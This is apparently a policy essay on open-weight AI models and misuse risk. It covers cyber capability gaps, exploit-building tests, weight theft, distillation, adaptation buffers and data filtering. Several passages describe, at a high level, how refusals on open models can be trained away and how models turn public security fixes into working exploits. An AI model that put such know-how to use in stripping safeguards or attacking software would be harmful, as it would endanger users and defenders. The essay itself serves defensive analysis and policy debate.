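The cost of running an open model is a small obstacle to an attacker. The largest ones are far too big for a home computer, but an attacker can rent the hardware or use a company that hosts them. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card also match the best models within a year, according to *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI.

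### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a length of time. *How far behind are open models*, for example, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. Recent estimates, from different tests, range from three to eight months.

| Source | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
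|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. Epoch AI's figures show no clear trend. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can grow even while the gap in months stays the same. The four-month gap in Epoch AI's May estimate was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

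A gap measured this way leaves out abilities that no open model has reached. In July, UK AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could also build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without human help. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

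Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of GLM-5.3's abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at other cyber tasks. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people see open ones as dangerous, but that doesn't make its test results wrong.

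Headline scores can overstate the capabilities of open models too. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, scored close to the best closed models on some benchmarks. But when CAISI and UK AISI had it attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

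### Stolen weights and copied answers

Stealing a model's weights would immediately close the gap for the thief. A state might keep the weights to itself, whereas a criminal group might sell them. Either way, defenders might not know they had lost their lead. Jailbreak resistance doesn't help here, because a thief can run the model without going through its developer.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is slower than jailbreaking but doesn't require it. It can pass on skills that the answers demonstrate, but not the filters that run alongside the original model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits than expected from its other results. Thezvi also thinks the model is "somewhat distilled" and expects it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

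Filters on a leading model may also slow down anyone who trains another model on its answers, because a blocked answer can't be used as training data. But they can't prevent the other model from learning to hack, since much of hacking is ordinary programming, and the copier can buy as many programming answers as the developer will sell.

### Buying time

Safeguards on the best models can still give defenders a head start. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this an adaptation buffer, the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available.

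She bases her argument on two cost trends. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper very quickly once somebody has reached it. The second trend matters for misuse because a model good enough to help a novice black out a power grid is still dangerous after a better one appears.

Toner therefore thinks that an indefinite effort to keep such models from spreading would fail, and would become more intrusive as it failed. She imagines a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up having to watch anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

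Jailbreak resistance matters to this argument because, if anyone can jailbreak a leading model, its dangerous capability is widely available from the day it launches. That leaves no buffer, or only the time before launch.

The value of a buffer depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a new capability would lead to 12 successful attacks a year if anyone could use it. If safeguards prevent all of them for the six months until open models catch up, they prevent six attacks. If defenders have done nothing in the meantime, attackers then succeed 12 times a year. If defenders have fixed half the weaknesses that attackers would have used, and attackers can't switch to the others, they succeed six times a year. That prevents another six attacks every year for as long as the capability remains a threat.

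Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity include helping operators of power grids and other essential services improve their defences, building the best models into security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. She says she isn't an expert in either field and means these as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to put more effort into adaptation, as a complement to restricting what models can do.

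Only some of this work fits into six months. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but nobody will develop and distribute a universal flu vaccine between one model release and the next, so the biological work has to begin when people can first see a capability coming. Toner judged that this point had already passed for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help.

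The buffer could also end without warning. Toner acknowledges that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

### Are defenders using the time?

In cybersecurity, restricting access to a model gave defenders a head start of a little under five months. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

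Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the delay between Mozilla publishing a security fix for its Firefox browser and sending the update to users. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and built working exploits for six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If a victim had loaded a malicious page, an attacker could have read the victim's files.

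Each flaw that defenders find and fix therefore gives anyone with an open model a brief opportunity to exploit it. The answer is to send out updates faster. A browser maker can probably do this, but it will be harder for a hospital whose equipment runs on old software.

In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Defenders also lost part of the buffer when Mythos 5 was suspended that month, because open-weight developers kept working.

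Biological preparation depends more on DNA sellers, vaccine makers and health agencies than on access to a model, so Glasswing's results don't apply to it. The DNA screening rules that Toner gives as an example came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A filter that works for another six months does little good in biology unless somebody is doing this slower preparation.

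### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training fails on open-weight models because the model still has the knowledge, so some researchers have tried to keep models from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the pre-training data in several stages. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

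That is far more effort than it takes to remove a refusal. The comparison isn't exact because one experiment measured willingness to answer and the other measured knowledge. But it makes sense that teaching a model a subject takes much longer than removing its refusal to discuss it.

The main practical difficulty is deciding what to remove from the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the material it was meant to catch, but only 44% of what it removed belonged in that category. It discarded over 8% of the training data, so more than 4% of the data was harmless text removed by mistake. The paper proposes storing knowledge of a dangerous subject in particular parameters during training and then deleting those parameters. Such methods can work with incomplete labels, because the model tends to store what it learns from unlabelled examples in the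 same parameters. One still worked when the labels covered only half of the harmful examples.

Another way to lose less good data is to remove only the dangerous words and sentences from a document, as Rathi and Radford (2026) do in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tested filtering on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that it reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. That is encouraging, though the leading open models are more than a thousand times larger.

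Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. Between ordinary training steps on filtered data, they added steps that did the reverse of training and made the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

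Results are less certain for specialised biology models, which work with genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still be able to recover harmful capabilities from filtered models by training them further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, which makes it hard to tell how much of the lost ability further training restores.

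Filtering looks least promising for hacking. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore took away less than ten of the 57 points that the new training would otherwise have added. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot couldn't have removed anything K3 had learned in pre-training. Even so, a model that is very good at programming will probably learn a lot about breaking programs whatever its developer leaves out.

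Filtering also can't control what users supply later. A model that has never read about a dangerous technique might still be able to explain a paper on it that someone pastes into the prompt. This would help a trained scientist, who knows which paper to look for, more than a novice.

### Shared standards and limits on release

Among models that developers run on their own servers, the most direct response to substitution is to make the weakest ones harder to jailbreak. In the earlier example, a rule that made model B cost $5,000 to jailbreak would help more than any improvement to model A. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its Minimal Standard for Safeguards when they buy AI systems, and use it as a starting point for international agreement. The necessary defences already exist, so the obstacle is mostly unwillingness to pay for them.

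This works much less well for open-weight models. A model could pass every jailbreak test at release, and an attacker could retrain it to stop refusing the same day. A useful standard for open models would have to test what they can do after such retraining, and developers would have to accept that some models fail.

It would also need to apply in more than one country. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. If the US restricted its own companies, attackers could use these systems instead. The White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US and Chinese governments have some common interest to build on, because neither wants terrorists or criminals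 to have these capabilities. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue explore whether the two countries could coordinate against such misuse.

Delaying a release is more realistic than forbidding it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Anthropic's tests show that the released model still had little protection. Two weeks is also too short for most defenders to do much. A delay of several months, with early access for people who maintain important software, would be much more useful, though a company would lose users if its rivals didn't wait. Toner favours modest delays of this kind because they lengthen the buffer without requiring permanent control.

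### The case for open weights

Open models have large benefits that hosted services can't fully match. UK AISI points out that a hospital or bank can run one privately, without sending data back to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. Nobody else can change or withdraw that copy later. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would have kept any model they had downloaded.

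Open weights also allow outsiders to study how safeguards fail. Much of what researchers know about shallow refusals, role confusion and internal signals of harm comes from experiments on open models, because such work requires access to the model's internals. Some of UK AISI's safety research also depends on open models. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that this openness "casts sunlight on technology" and makes it safer. It also accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hamper their open competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, given how much money those companies stand to make, but their warnings about open models could still be true.

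Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in the same article, called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Each point seems right for some defenders. A technology company with its own security team can use a new model as quickly as an attacker can, while most hospitals have to wait for someone to build it into a product.

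Open weights also reduce the power of a few companies to decide who gets the best tools. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for vetted users exclude some honest people, but an independent researcher whom both companies reject can still download GLM-5.3. An extortion gang can download it too, because a developer can't publish a model's weights for researchers without also making them available to criminals.

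The feared wave of attacks has not been visible so far. Blanco reports that in early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But investigators rarely know which model an attacker used, and when the attacker runs a downloaded copy, no developer is in a position to notice the attack and report it.
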